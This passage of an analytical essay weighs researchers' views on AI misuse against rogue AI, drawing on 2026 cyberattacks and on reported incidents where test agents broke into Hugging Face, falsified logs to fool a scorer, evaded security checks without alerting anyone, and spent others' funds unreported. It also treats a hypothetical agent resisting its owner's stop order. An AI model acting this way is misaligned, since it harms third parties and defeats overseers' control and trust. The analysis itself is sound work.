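Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about time is stronger, but it allows more intervention than its tone suggests. If restrictions gain only a few months, governments should use those months to strengthen defences. That is also Anthropic's reason for limiting access to Mythos, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that tests before release could help by giving defenders time to prepare. The remaining disagreement is about compulsory and lasting limits. By Kapoor and Narayanan's own test, the case for those limits depends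 less on precaution as evidence of real attacks accumulates.

They acknowledge a weakness in their alternative, resilience. It requires the legislature to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, and the US government is poor at both. Extraordinary action appeals to officials partly because one branch of government can order it alone.

### The British argument that attackers gain first

In September 2026, Dave Chismon, a senior official at the British government's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). He began with a maxim from the computer security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers' problems are always technical and defenders' problems are always political.

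Heaton (2026), a technology consultant, explains the NCSC's argument in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*. An attacker who tests a weakness gets a clear answer about whether it works, and AI is good at problems like that. A defender has to find the money to replace an old server, agree a time to install repairs, and get approval for a change that might break something, and better AI doesn't settle who pays or who takes the blame.

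Chismon's argument directly challenges LeCun, who expects good people's AI to stay ahead of criminals' AI, because good people with better AI may still wait months for permission to switch off a server. It challenges Kapoor and Narayanan less, because they want public money for these neglected organisations. It concerns the short term, so it doesn't refute The Batch's prediction that software will eventually become safer.

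### The record of autumn 2026

When Chismon wrote, software makers were repairing flaws at record rates, but officials had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. The situation was similar in early November, when the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Horne pointed out that the Linux kernel project alone had repaired more than 1,000 flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Up to then, the public evidence favoured the optimists, since AI was visibly helping people repair software and the predicted wave of attacks had not appeared.

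Fixing a record number of flaws doesn't guarantee fewer attacks, though. If AI raises the number of flaws people find in a year from 20,000 to 40,000, and attackers still exploit one in 100, the number they exploit rises from 200 to 400.

On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the attackers combined automated tools made for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of these tools, which had reportedly been used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

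The announcement supports Kapoor and Narayanan on several points. The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness and judged that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It also found the attacks easy to detect, though future tools may be stealthier. Those findings favour spending on basic defences over controls on AI. The resale of commercial access shows that keeping a model closed doesn't stop criminals from using it.

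The same announcement counts against LeCun's claim that people greatly overstate the danger of cyberattacks, and complicates his defence of open models. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had used an open model to search for software flaws, which was one reason they saw little marginal risk there. Open models now help attackers find and exploit weaknesses. They make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than giving attackers new abilities, but this lets an attacker try thousands of organisations instead of ten, and find forgotten passwords that were safe only because nobody had time to look for them.

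A week later the NCSC raised its assessment again in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that the AI Security Institute had built, in which the testers had planted no flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that the agency told organisations to expose less to the internet and install security patches within hours. Few organisations of the kind Chismon described could do that. The test did not measure how many criminals have such models, but the result weakens the argument that AI merely extends tools defenders can already cope with.

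In November the NCSC had also predicted, in *Cyber chief* (2026), AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. People had already used AI to attack companies and government agencies in the espionage campaign, and reportedly to attack the European Commission. These cases support warnings by Bengio and others that people would use AI for serious attacks, and make it harder to describe such attacks as scenarios for a James Bond villain. None was the kind of catastrophe that Ng doubted in 2023.

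## July to December 2026: AI agents that broke into systems without a malicious user

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that gave them no permission to access the company's systems. Unlike in cyberattacks where spies and criminals used AI, no person chose the target. Anthropic and Meta then made similar admissions about their own agents, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

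These incidents are awkward for researchers who think the danger comes from malicious people, because they caused harm without a malicious person being involved. They also fell far short of an AI takeover.

### What OpenAI asked its agents to do

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent is supposed to exploit a known flaw in a program to reach a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other route would count as a failure. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They took no payment, but OpenAI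 could remove non-public information from their report.

Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident.

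OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task found a place where it could leave messages for others. About 1,200 agents joined in, and they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting the flaws. But some had got onto the internet and read the ExploitGym paper, which led them to expect an automated scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. They started looking for ways to fool it. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the scorer worked.

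The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Most of them stopped early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Agents also took full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring produced an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion, and OpenAI staff connected the two events a day later.

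The agents gained nothing from the attack, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag. An agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it already had.

### What the agents recognised and what they hid

Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that the agents recognised the attack as out of bounds. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90 per cent took part.

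A few agents refused, and OpenAI quotes some that called the attack unethical and left the message board. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system. But such objections rarely changed what the agents did. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, but went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

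The agents put far more effort into deceiving software than into deceiving people. At least a fifth of those in the records considered falsifying the log of their own actions to make it appear to the scorer that they had used the permitted flaw. About 7 per cent altered part of a log, though every case that Wijk and colleagues found was a small experiment. Agents also often tried to get past automated security checks at both companies.

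The agents seldom wrote about hiding from humans. The clearest examples were malicious submissions to Hugging Face with harmless-sounding descriptions. But no agent alerted a person to the attack, and the investigators found at most six that considered doing so.

A major limitation of these findings is that the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records, which were too long for three people to read. Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them, or that they had missed subtler tampering.

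OpenAI concluded that the agents' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and traced part of the problem to training. In one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly cheated by probing the systems around them, and training then reinforced this. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company considered the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security.

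### Anthropic's four incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes Anthropic's early admission that Claude had gained access to the systems of three organisations.

Anthropic had told the models that they were attacking a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents.

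The break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models were more excusable than those by OpenAI's agents, which broke a rule, because Anthropic had told Claude to break into systems it described as fake. But continuing an attack after noticing that the target is real is unsafe, even when the attack was assigned.

Other cases soon came out. Newport mentions Meta's admission that one of its agents had exploited a flaw in another company's service. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, cite OpenAI agents that used an old wiki website to communicate despite restrictions, and others that attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code.

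### Harm without a culprit

No one with bad intent directed the agents, so none of this was misuse. The companies had asked the agents to hack, but only inside a test.

The incidents are compatible with the claim that malicious people are the greater danger. Agents with deep access to Hugging Face were mostly looking for clues about a test. One decided against an action that could have restarted or deleted the company's machines, citing "huge ethical risks". A criminal gang with the same access might have demanded a ransom or sold the data. OpenAI warns that people may deliberately use comparable abilities once other models have them.

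But the incidents count against one argument for dismissing misalignment. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected systems that chase a score, like the one in the boat-racing game, to be more useless than dangerous. OpenAI cites the same boat in its account of the Hugging Face attack as an early case of **reward hacking**, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The agents of July 2026 were also chasing a score, and they were useless too in the sense that the attack gained them nothing, but their shortcut involved breaking into another company's servers.

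### LeCun's reading

In an interview published on 1 October, LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do". He blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the isolated computers that should have contained the agents. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity.

He blamed much of the alarm on effective altruism, a philosophical movement with many followers in AI safety, and said its adherents in the laboratories suffered from "paranoia". He called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "deluded". These remarks are about the people giving the warnings and don't help explain what the agents did.

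LeCun made a broader argument in Seoul on 12 October, where he opposed calls to slow AI development. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports for a South Korean news site that he called an AI takeover science fiction and said today's AI was not smart enough to control humanity. He thought it mostly reproduced what people already know, except in mathematics and software. He repeated that progress would be gradual, so no superhuman AI could suddenly take charge. He also said that developing AI with proper safety standards was safer than building jets.

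He also said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models (train them further) so that they don't give dangerous answers. In 2024 he had agreed with his critics that such models were "not controllable", a view that fits the Hugging Face attack better.

#### Did the agents do what they were asked?

In the Hugging Face case, the instructions allowed one route to the flag, but the agents took others while noting in their reasoning that this was outside the task. LeCun's description fits Anthropic's incidents better, because the models there carried out the attacks they had been assigned.

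An AI agent can follow the exact wording of an instruction and still be misaligned, because alignment depends on the intent behind the instruction. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, compare AI agents to the genies of folklore, who grant wishes exactly as worded, to the wisher's regret. In one of their examples, a user asked for a place in a full gym class, and the agent got it by cancelling other people's reservations. Raghavan and Schneier propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions depart from what a person meant.

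Raghavan and Schneier also count the Hugging Face attack as a task completed against its controllers' intentions. This is too generous to the agents, because OpenAI stated the limit that mattered, whereas Midas forgot to exclude his daughter when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.

LeCun could reply that training is also a kind of request. If OpenAI rewarded agents for high scores, including scores obtained by cheating, then the agents were obeying the objective OpenAI had actually given them, and that objective was a mistake. Russell made a similar point to LeCun in 2019 about Facebook's pursuit of clicks.

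#### Were the incidents preventable?

LeCun's argument is stronger here. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that protect its public products. It later found in an experiment that the instructions and software around ChatGPT could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what it meant.

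"Leaky" is a little unfair, since OpenAI had tested the sandbox and the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. A hundredfold reduction may also be too small at this scale. If, for illustration, 10 per cent of 20,000 agents would attack infrastructure without the safeguards, 20 would still do so with them. In July, one agent's message was enough to start a board that drew in more than a thousand others.

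LeCun's optimism also depends on engineers taking the precautions. He argued in 2023 that if people could not make a powerful AI system safe, they would not build it. One of the richest companies in the field later ran a model it didn't understand without using safeguards it already had. LeCun has "zero concerns", although he too criticises the laboratories' grasp of security. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher who made the same criticism that week cited this weakness as one of the main reasons why AI might do "great harm to the world".

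### Other arguments against the word "rogue"

Newport agrees with LeCun that the companies were negligent but gives a different reason. He argues that a language model produces text that plausibly follows from what came before, and that plausible text is not always acceptable. A program that repeatedly asks such a model what to do next, and uses hacking tools to carry out the answers, will sometimes do something appalling. He compares this to strapping a weed trimmer to a dog and being surprised when it damages the neighbours' cars. He points out that nobody fears Tesla's driving software or DeepMind's protein-folding program will go rogue, although both are also powerful.

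He is persuasive about the negligence. His explanation of the behaviour fits the evidence less well, because the agents repeatedly stated the rule they were breaking, and knowing it usually didn't stop them. His argument also offers little reassurance about the future, since companies are building more of these agents and giving them more to do.

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, a philosophical essay written with Nobel Suhendra for *Noema*, Archer (2026) argues that the idea of rogue AI contradicts itself. The feared machine would be intelligent enough to overpower everyone but too stupid to notice that its instruction had become absurd. A truly general intelligence would question the plan. On this account, language models can't do that because they only continue a story that people have begun. If so, the Hugging Face attack shows the limits of the models' intelligence rather than the start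 of a revolt.

A system can be dangerous without being generally intelligent, though this view may be right about what counts as general intelligence. An agent that can break into a power company is arguably more dangerous if it can't see that its plan is absurd. Some agents did question the plan in July. A few of those left and others carried on, so an agent's ability to object did not determine whether it continued.

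### Kapoor and Narayanan revise their view

Kapoor and Narayanan responded at much greater length than LeCun. In their 14 September essay of more than 13,000 words, they look for a middle ground between security practitioners and AI safety researchers. The security practitioners largely saw companies that had neglected basic precautions, while many of the safety researchers saw a crisis of alignment, which they expect to get worse as agents learn to reason covertly.

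Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the practitioners that this is primarily a security problem. They say OpenAI did not protect itself adequately and that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they reject the idea that companies need only apply 30-year-old security techniques. In their view, the problem of keeping control of increasingly capable agents remains unsolved, and they want research, usable tools and changes inside companies to address it.

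They share the safety community's sense of urgency but would spend extra money on controlling agents before aligning them. They would rather identify each danger and defend against it, and they object to treating a rogue agent as catastrophic in itself, as though its existence led to endless dangers. They put cyberattacks first, because agents can now carry them out autonomously, and want separate defences against biological and military risks.

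OpenAI's findings support both halves of this argument. Better security would have stopped the agents, and they would not have exploited the weak security if they had been better aligned. A company has reason to invest in both security and alignment if it can't be sure of either.

#### Liability

Kapoor and Narayanan want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. Their proposal avoids the best objection to California's SB 1047, which was Li and Ng's complaint that the bill would punish developers for what strangers did with their models. That objection would not apply to the July case, because OpenAI was the developer, the user and the owner of the computers.

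Blame is harder to assign when a customer runs the agent or somebody has altered an open-weight model. Liability also works only up to what a company can pay. It should make a laboratory more careful about breaking into Hugging Face, but no court could collect full damages for a catastrophe. Besides liability, Kapoor and Narayanan call for standards on how AI companies govern themselves, to slow a culture of moving fast and breaking things.

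#### What they got wrong

Kapoor and Narayanan list three mistakes in their earlier work:

- They paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, as opposed to when the public uses it.
- They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions to control their agents.
- They underplayed how uneven AI progress is, and so underestimated how quickly it could advance in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

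The first of these supports a claim in *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and others, that the danger would start inside the laboratories. The controls that Narayanan had expected hospitals, banks and law firms to build would have made no difference in July.

The second affects more of their theory. They had expected companies to prevent many accidents because unreliable products lose customers. But an internal research model has no customers to notice when it fails badly.

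Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argued that people could keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They haven't abandoned this view, and are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capabilities, but they now add the condition that companies and governments make the right investments. Their view of cyberattacks has changed more. They think it plausible that agents will upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and although they aren't certain, they consider the evidence strong enough to justify urgent action.

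#### What they say has held up

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents' misbehaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. The public reacted fiercely even though the damage was small, and Kapoor and Narayanan credit the safety community with keeping up pressure on the companies. If dangerous behaviour always appears first in a weak and clumsy form, people will have time to respond.

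The aftermath partly supports this. OpenAI quarantined the main model, paused some of its training and put its largest planned run on hold. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted roughly this response from the owners of a paperclip-stealing robot.

Agents left their first known message in May, and an OpenAI team saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the break-in. The warning came early, as the hypothesis predicts, but it did not prevent the attack. The evidence is also biased toward clumsy agents, because an agent that hid its tracks well would not appear in any list of incidents. The record can show that some misbehaving agents are bad at hiding what they do, but not that all of them are.

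### Bengio at the Security Council

Bengio gave the opposing account to the United Nations Security Council in a speech published on 23 September. He said that agents from leading companies had acted "against instructions" and had done things that would be crimes if a person did them. They had escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

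The investigators' evidence supports Bengio against LeCun on instructions. Bengio's summary of the concealment is accurate, but a diplomat listening to the speech could easily have imagined machines plotting to deceive their makers. The details are less dark. When the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to evade detection, they were mostly trying to get past automated checks, and the falsified logs that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments.

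Bengio acknowledged that many people suspected a marketing stunt, and replied that independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. Hugging Face reported the intrusion five days before OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, which is further evidence that OpenAI did not invent it for publicity.

Bengio named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power and loss of control. LeCun also fears the concentration of power. Bengio wants developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to deploy. A rule about training would have covered the kind of internal model that attacked Hugging Face. He also wants governments to license frontier AI and require liability insurance, as they do in other dangerous industries.

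Bengio therefore agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan that companies should pay for the harm their systems do. Compulsory insurance would strengthen this liability, because an insurer has to look at a company's precautions before anything goes wrong. They disagree about licences, which Narayanan and Kapoor rejected in 2025 as a form of nonproliferation.

### Do the incidents make takeover more likely?

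In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) said the attack was "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels than he had believed possible. He wrote that if someone had published it as fiction on an AI safety forum, readers would have dismissed it as too obvious.

A correct prediction should count in a view's favour, by an amount that depends on what the other side expected. Suppose a person puts the chance of a takeover at 2 per cent, and thinks an incident like this is three times as likely in a world heading for one as in a world that isn't. The odds then rise from 2:98 to 6:98, a probability of about 5.8 per cent. On LeCun's reading, the incident was equally likely in both worlds because a bad sandbox would leak in either, so the estimate should stay at 2 per cent. Someone who had expected agents to obey a clear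 instruction, or companies to supervise them, can't make that argument, because the incident was unlikely on their view.

The attack bears most directly on instrumental convergence, the argument that power is useful for almost any goal. In 2023 Bengio could support it mainly with theory. Wijk and colleagues used software to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack at its peak. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer, or access to it, and 66 as having a broader interest in acquiring credentials or shared infrastructure. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, but OpenAI also describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and collected access because it might be useful to the group. LeCun may well be right that machines have no desire for power, and nobody had given these agents one, but they sought power as a means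 to pass a test.

The evidence on self-preservation is different, because agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, and one asked another to accept "permadeath". A robot with a survival instinct would not do this, but Russell's robot, which protects itself only so that it can fetch the coffee, might. It would need to have no chance of getting its own coffee and still be able to help others get theirs. Many of the volunteers believed that they could no longer succeed at their own tasks.

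The agents lacked several things that a takeover would require. They had no aim beyond their tests and the group trying to beat those tests. They did not meaningfully resist their operators, and the attack dwindled when most of their runs ended. They quarrelled, got in each other's way and spent days attacking a company for information that could not have improved their scores. The conditions were also unusual, with impossible tasks, an assignment to hack, very long runs and fewer safeguards than the public versions have.

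A test with the safeguards off shows what a model will do when little restrains it. It provides less evidence about whether the model could defeat active safeguards, which is where LeCun, Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with those who forecast a takeover. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

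## Whether the position is consistent

If an AI system can help a terrorist kill millions of people, researchers who fear malicious users but dismiss rogue AI need a reason not to worry about what the system might do by itself. Even researchers whose beliefs are consistent may abandon them when events make them awkward, so what each researcher has said since 2023 also matters.

### The argument from misuse to takeover

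The case that the two beliefs conflict has four premises:

1. AI will become able to do most of the skilled work of a catastrophe for a person who asks.
2. A system that can do this work for a person can also do it when nobody has asked.
3. Only two things would then prevent a catastrophe: the system's goals, which may give it no reason to cause one, and the limits that people place on it, such as monitoring and restricted access.
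4. Nobody can be sure that the goals and limits will hold in every such system.

Anyone who fears catastrophic misuse of AI should therefore have some fear of AI causing a catastrophe that nobody told it to cause, though that fear could still be only a hundredth as strong.

*How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio's May 2023 essay, supports most of the premises, although he did not combine them in this way. He reasoned that brains are biological machines, so a computer could in principle match them. A computer that learned as well as a person would surpass people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read the whole internet. People could probably state its goals in ordinary language, so almost anyone could give it a terrible one. LeCun accepts the start of this reasoning, since he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain.

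Some fears of misuse don't depend on premise 1. Suppose a trained biologist has a laboratory and the materials for a weapon but can't get one step to work, and a chatbot solves the problem. The chatbot has made an attack much more likely, but it couldn't have carried one out itself. Most fears about biological weapons are still of this kind. AI already does much more of the work in computer attacks. Claude did most of the tactical work in the 2025 espionage campaign, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although no person had chosen it as a target. Premises 1 and 2 are already true for break-ins on that scale.

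The catastrophe in the argument's conclusion is also not necessarily a takeover. An AI system that released a plague could kill millions of people without ruling anyone afterwards. Richards and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that, to stay in power, an AI system would need electricity, repairs and new chips, which people supply. Someone could accept all four premises as applied to plagues and power cuts and still think a takeover is much less likely.

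Bengio's 2023 formula helps to show how far apart the two fears can reasonably be. It combined the chances of affordable superhuman AI (*A*), a malicious order (*B*), dangerous misalignment (*C*) and a successful defence (*D*). Taken separately, the two risks are:

- catastrophe that a person orders: *A* × *B* × (1 − *D*)
- catastrophe that nobody orders: *A* × *C* × (1 − *D*)

Dividing the risk of a catastrophe that nobody orders by the risk of one that somebody orders leaves *C*/*B*, because *A* cancels out. If *B* is 90 per cent and *C* is 10 per cent, the first kind is a ninth as likely as the second. The belief that AI is far from human-level intelligence lowers both risks by the same proportion, so it can't justify fearing only one of them.

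Someone who puts catastrophic misuse at 10 per cent and takeover at Ng's figure of one in ten million must therefore think either that malicious orders are a million times as likely as dangerous misalignment, or that defences work far better against a machine acting alone. The second view is plausible up to a point, because a malicious user can supply money, bank accounts, physical labour and a computer that nobody else can switch off. A machine acting alone would have to get all of these itself.

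### Which premises the researchers deny

**Andrew Ng** denies premise 1 because he doubts that AI will give anyone a practical way to kill millions, so the argument doesn't apply to him. His beliefs are consistent, but only because he fears neither kind of catastrophe. Much worse attacks could prove him wrong. The AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 were frequent, but none came close to killing millions.

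**Yann LeCun** denies premise 1 for current models. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, he called AI tools powerful but "still not very good at reasoning". For future machines, he mainly denies premise 4, because he expects engineers to build in safe objectives and guardrails.

LeCun's reassurance about current models won't apply to the machines he wants to build. He considers language models limited partly because they can't plan, but his own systems would plan. According to 박, he said in Seoul that robots would need an entirely new kind of AI that predicts the next action, so that they can do things nobody trained them to do. In his essay, Bengio treats systems that pursue goals as the most likely to go rogue. The safest AI he could imagine would understand the world but have no agency. LeCun also wants AI that understands the world, but he would give it objectives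 to pursue. If he succeeds, safety will depend on guardrails that nobody has yet tested in a machine of that ability.

LeCun also concedes premise 4 when he argues that good AI will defeat bad AI, since he assumes that someone will build a dangerous system through malice or bad design. He can consistently expect the good AI to win, but his argument leaves some chance that it loses. That chance is hard to reconcile with his statement that he is not worried "at all" about extinction.

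Recent incidents make premise 4 harder to deny. LeCun could explain the Hugging Face attack by saying that OpenAI had told its agents to hack. But The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026), an issue of Ng's newsletter, lists cases in which the task was harmless. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and the model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website in Philadelphia. An OpenAI agent spent someone else's test cryptocurrency to finish a task and did not report it. These failures were small, but they show that unwanted behaviour isn't confined to hacking tests. The unsigned article recommends better engineering and safety practices instead of a pause in development.

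**Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor** accept more of the argument than Ng or LeCun do. In their September 2026 essay, they in effect accept premises 1 and 2 for cyberattacks but want to assess every other danger separately. This restriction is fair, because an agent that can break into a server may be useless in a laboratory.

On premise 4, they accept that attempts to give a system the right goals can fail, and they rely on limits to contain the system if that happens. The AI Futures Project expects such limits to help for a time but not to last.

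Persuasion matters here because a machine without hands could talk people into doing its physical work. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much more persuasive than trained people. The AI Futures Project replies that someone who had only ever known their own village could not have foreseen Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan, so there is no reason to think that the most persuasive person so far marks the limit. This reply shows that AI might surpass people at persuasion, but it gives no evidence that it will. But a system might not need to surpass them if it could be as persuasive as a gifted politician in a million private conversations at once.

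These researchers do not contradict themselves by fearing misuse more than takeover. They have given reasons for thinking takeover is less likely, but LeCun's reasons and those of Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule it out. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to have ruled it out.

### A person who orders an AI to seize power

The argument so far depends on either a person or a machine choosing the goal, but some cases fit neither description. In April 2023, someone told Auto-GPT, an early program that turned a language model into an agent, to destroy humanity. It was far too weak to do so, but a similar order to a stronger agent could be dangerous.

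Suppose a man downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and tells an agent to make him ruler of his country. The agent steals money and passwords, as he wanted. This is misuse. The agent then works out that the man might be arrested or lose his nerve, either of which would stop it from making him ruler, so it copies itself onto computers he doesn't know about. When he does lose his nerve and tells it to stop, it continues, because stopping would defeat its goal. It is now a rogue AI, although it still has the goal he gave it.

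If the agent always obeys him, the case remains misuse and he becomes a dictator. Other people might not notice much difference at first, since they can't stop the agent in either case. The difference could matter later, because a human ruler needs living subjects and will eventually die.

Bengio's essay avoids the problem of classification by defining a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity, regardless of who wanted the harm. In a section called "Genocidal Humans", Bengio argues that the fastest route to such a system is for someone to build it on purpose. People with murderous intentions are rare and usually lack the means. A nuclear bomb takes enormous amounts of money and expertise to build, and it destroys one city or region. If the method for building a rogue AI became public and the hardware became cheap, one person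 might be able to do much more damage.

Bengio also gives an example in which an army tells an AI system to destroy an enemy's computer networks. The system decides that it needs more experience and data to do this well, and comes to treat the enemy's people as obstacles. The army intended a different harm, so the case combines misuse with misalignment.

A would-be dictator could use AI to dominate others even if, as LeCun claims, machines have no wish to dominate. LeCun's guardrails would not stop the dictator if he can remove them from his own copy, and making AI more obedient would only make it more useful to him. LeCun would have to rely on other people's AI to defeat the dictator's.

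Malicious use is also a problem for those who hope that solving alignment will make AI safe. A system that perfectly follows its user's intentions is dangerous if the user wants to be a dictator. Bengio acknowledges that even if researchers knew how to build a safe superintelligence, it isn't clear how to prevent people from building an unsafe one.

Narayanan and Kapoor's methods of control depend on an operator who wants to use them. The man would turn off the monitoring and the circuit breaker. That leaves downstream defences, such as banks that question large transfers, patched software, and officials who check unusual orders. These protect people no matter who or what is attacking, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience. But the case also supports the restrictions on open models that they oppose, because a developer can do nothing once the man has downloaded the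 model.

In 2023 Bengio wanted to ban autonomous agents based on AI more powerful than GPT-4. Companies now sell such agents widely. He also hoped that better education, better mental health care and less inequality would reduce the number of people who want to build a rogue AI. By his own reasoning one person could be enough, so these reforms might make attempts rarer but would not remove the danger. He rejected constant surveillance by a world dictatorship because he expected such a government to care most about keeping its own power. He has since become more alarmed, and in BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), he calls for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls.

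Anyone who counts the would-be dictator as a case of misuse can still call misuse the greatest danger. But that danger then includes an autonomous AI system that nobody can stop, which people who warn of takeover also fear.

### What the researchers have said since 2023

A person changes their mind when they accept something they used to deny, or withdraw a prediction. If they hold the same views but talk more about something else, only their emphasis has changed. The table compares the researchers' main public statements. A dash means the public record has too little information for a fair entry.

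| Researcher | Harms named | Severity allowed | View of takeover | Response to reported misuse | Policy favoured | Changes since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Concentrated control of information; some misuse | Low for misuse, high for concentrated power | Science fiction | Accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation | Open models | Concedes that AI can invent a little in mathematics and coding |
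| Ng | Bias, lost jobs, fraud, sexual deepfakes | Limited; doubts that AI will cause mass deaths | Science fiction | Accuses companies of cherry-picking incidents | Rules for applications, not models | More attention to deliberate misuse |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Inequality and other systemic harms; cyberattacks; bioweapons | Serious; cyberattacks are urgent | Speculative; the risk may be zero | Accept the danger and debate the remedy | Resilience, control of agents, company liability | Admit three mistakes about safety |
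| Mitchell | Disinformation, bias, economic disruption | Well short of extinction | Not plausible | — | — | — |
| Etzioni | Deepfakes and automated propaganda | Could swing a major election | Rejects it; agents are "still tools" | Built a deepfake detector | — | Admits he was wrong about the 2024 election |
| Li | Bias, deepfakes and other present harms | — | Has said little | — | Public investment in research; no liability for other people's misuse | — |

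**LeCun** has changed very little. His concession about mathematics and coding is a small change of mind about what language models can do, and it hasn't affected his view of takeover. His 2024 view that these models were "not controllable" and his later confidence in safety training can both be right if the training usually works and determined users sometimes defeat it, so this is a change of emphasis. The change is convenient for him, because in 2024 he was using the models' faults to argue for his own design, and in 2026 he was opposing calls to slow AI development.

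LeCun's statements about AI as a technology are harder to reconcile. He told Axios that there is "nothing qualitatively different" between AI and earlier technological revolutions. He also expects machines to match people in every domain, which no earlier technology has done. The two views are compatible only if his remark to Axios was about today's AI.

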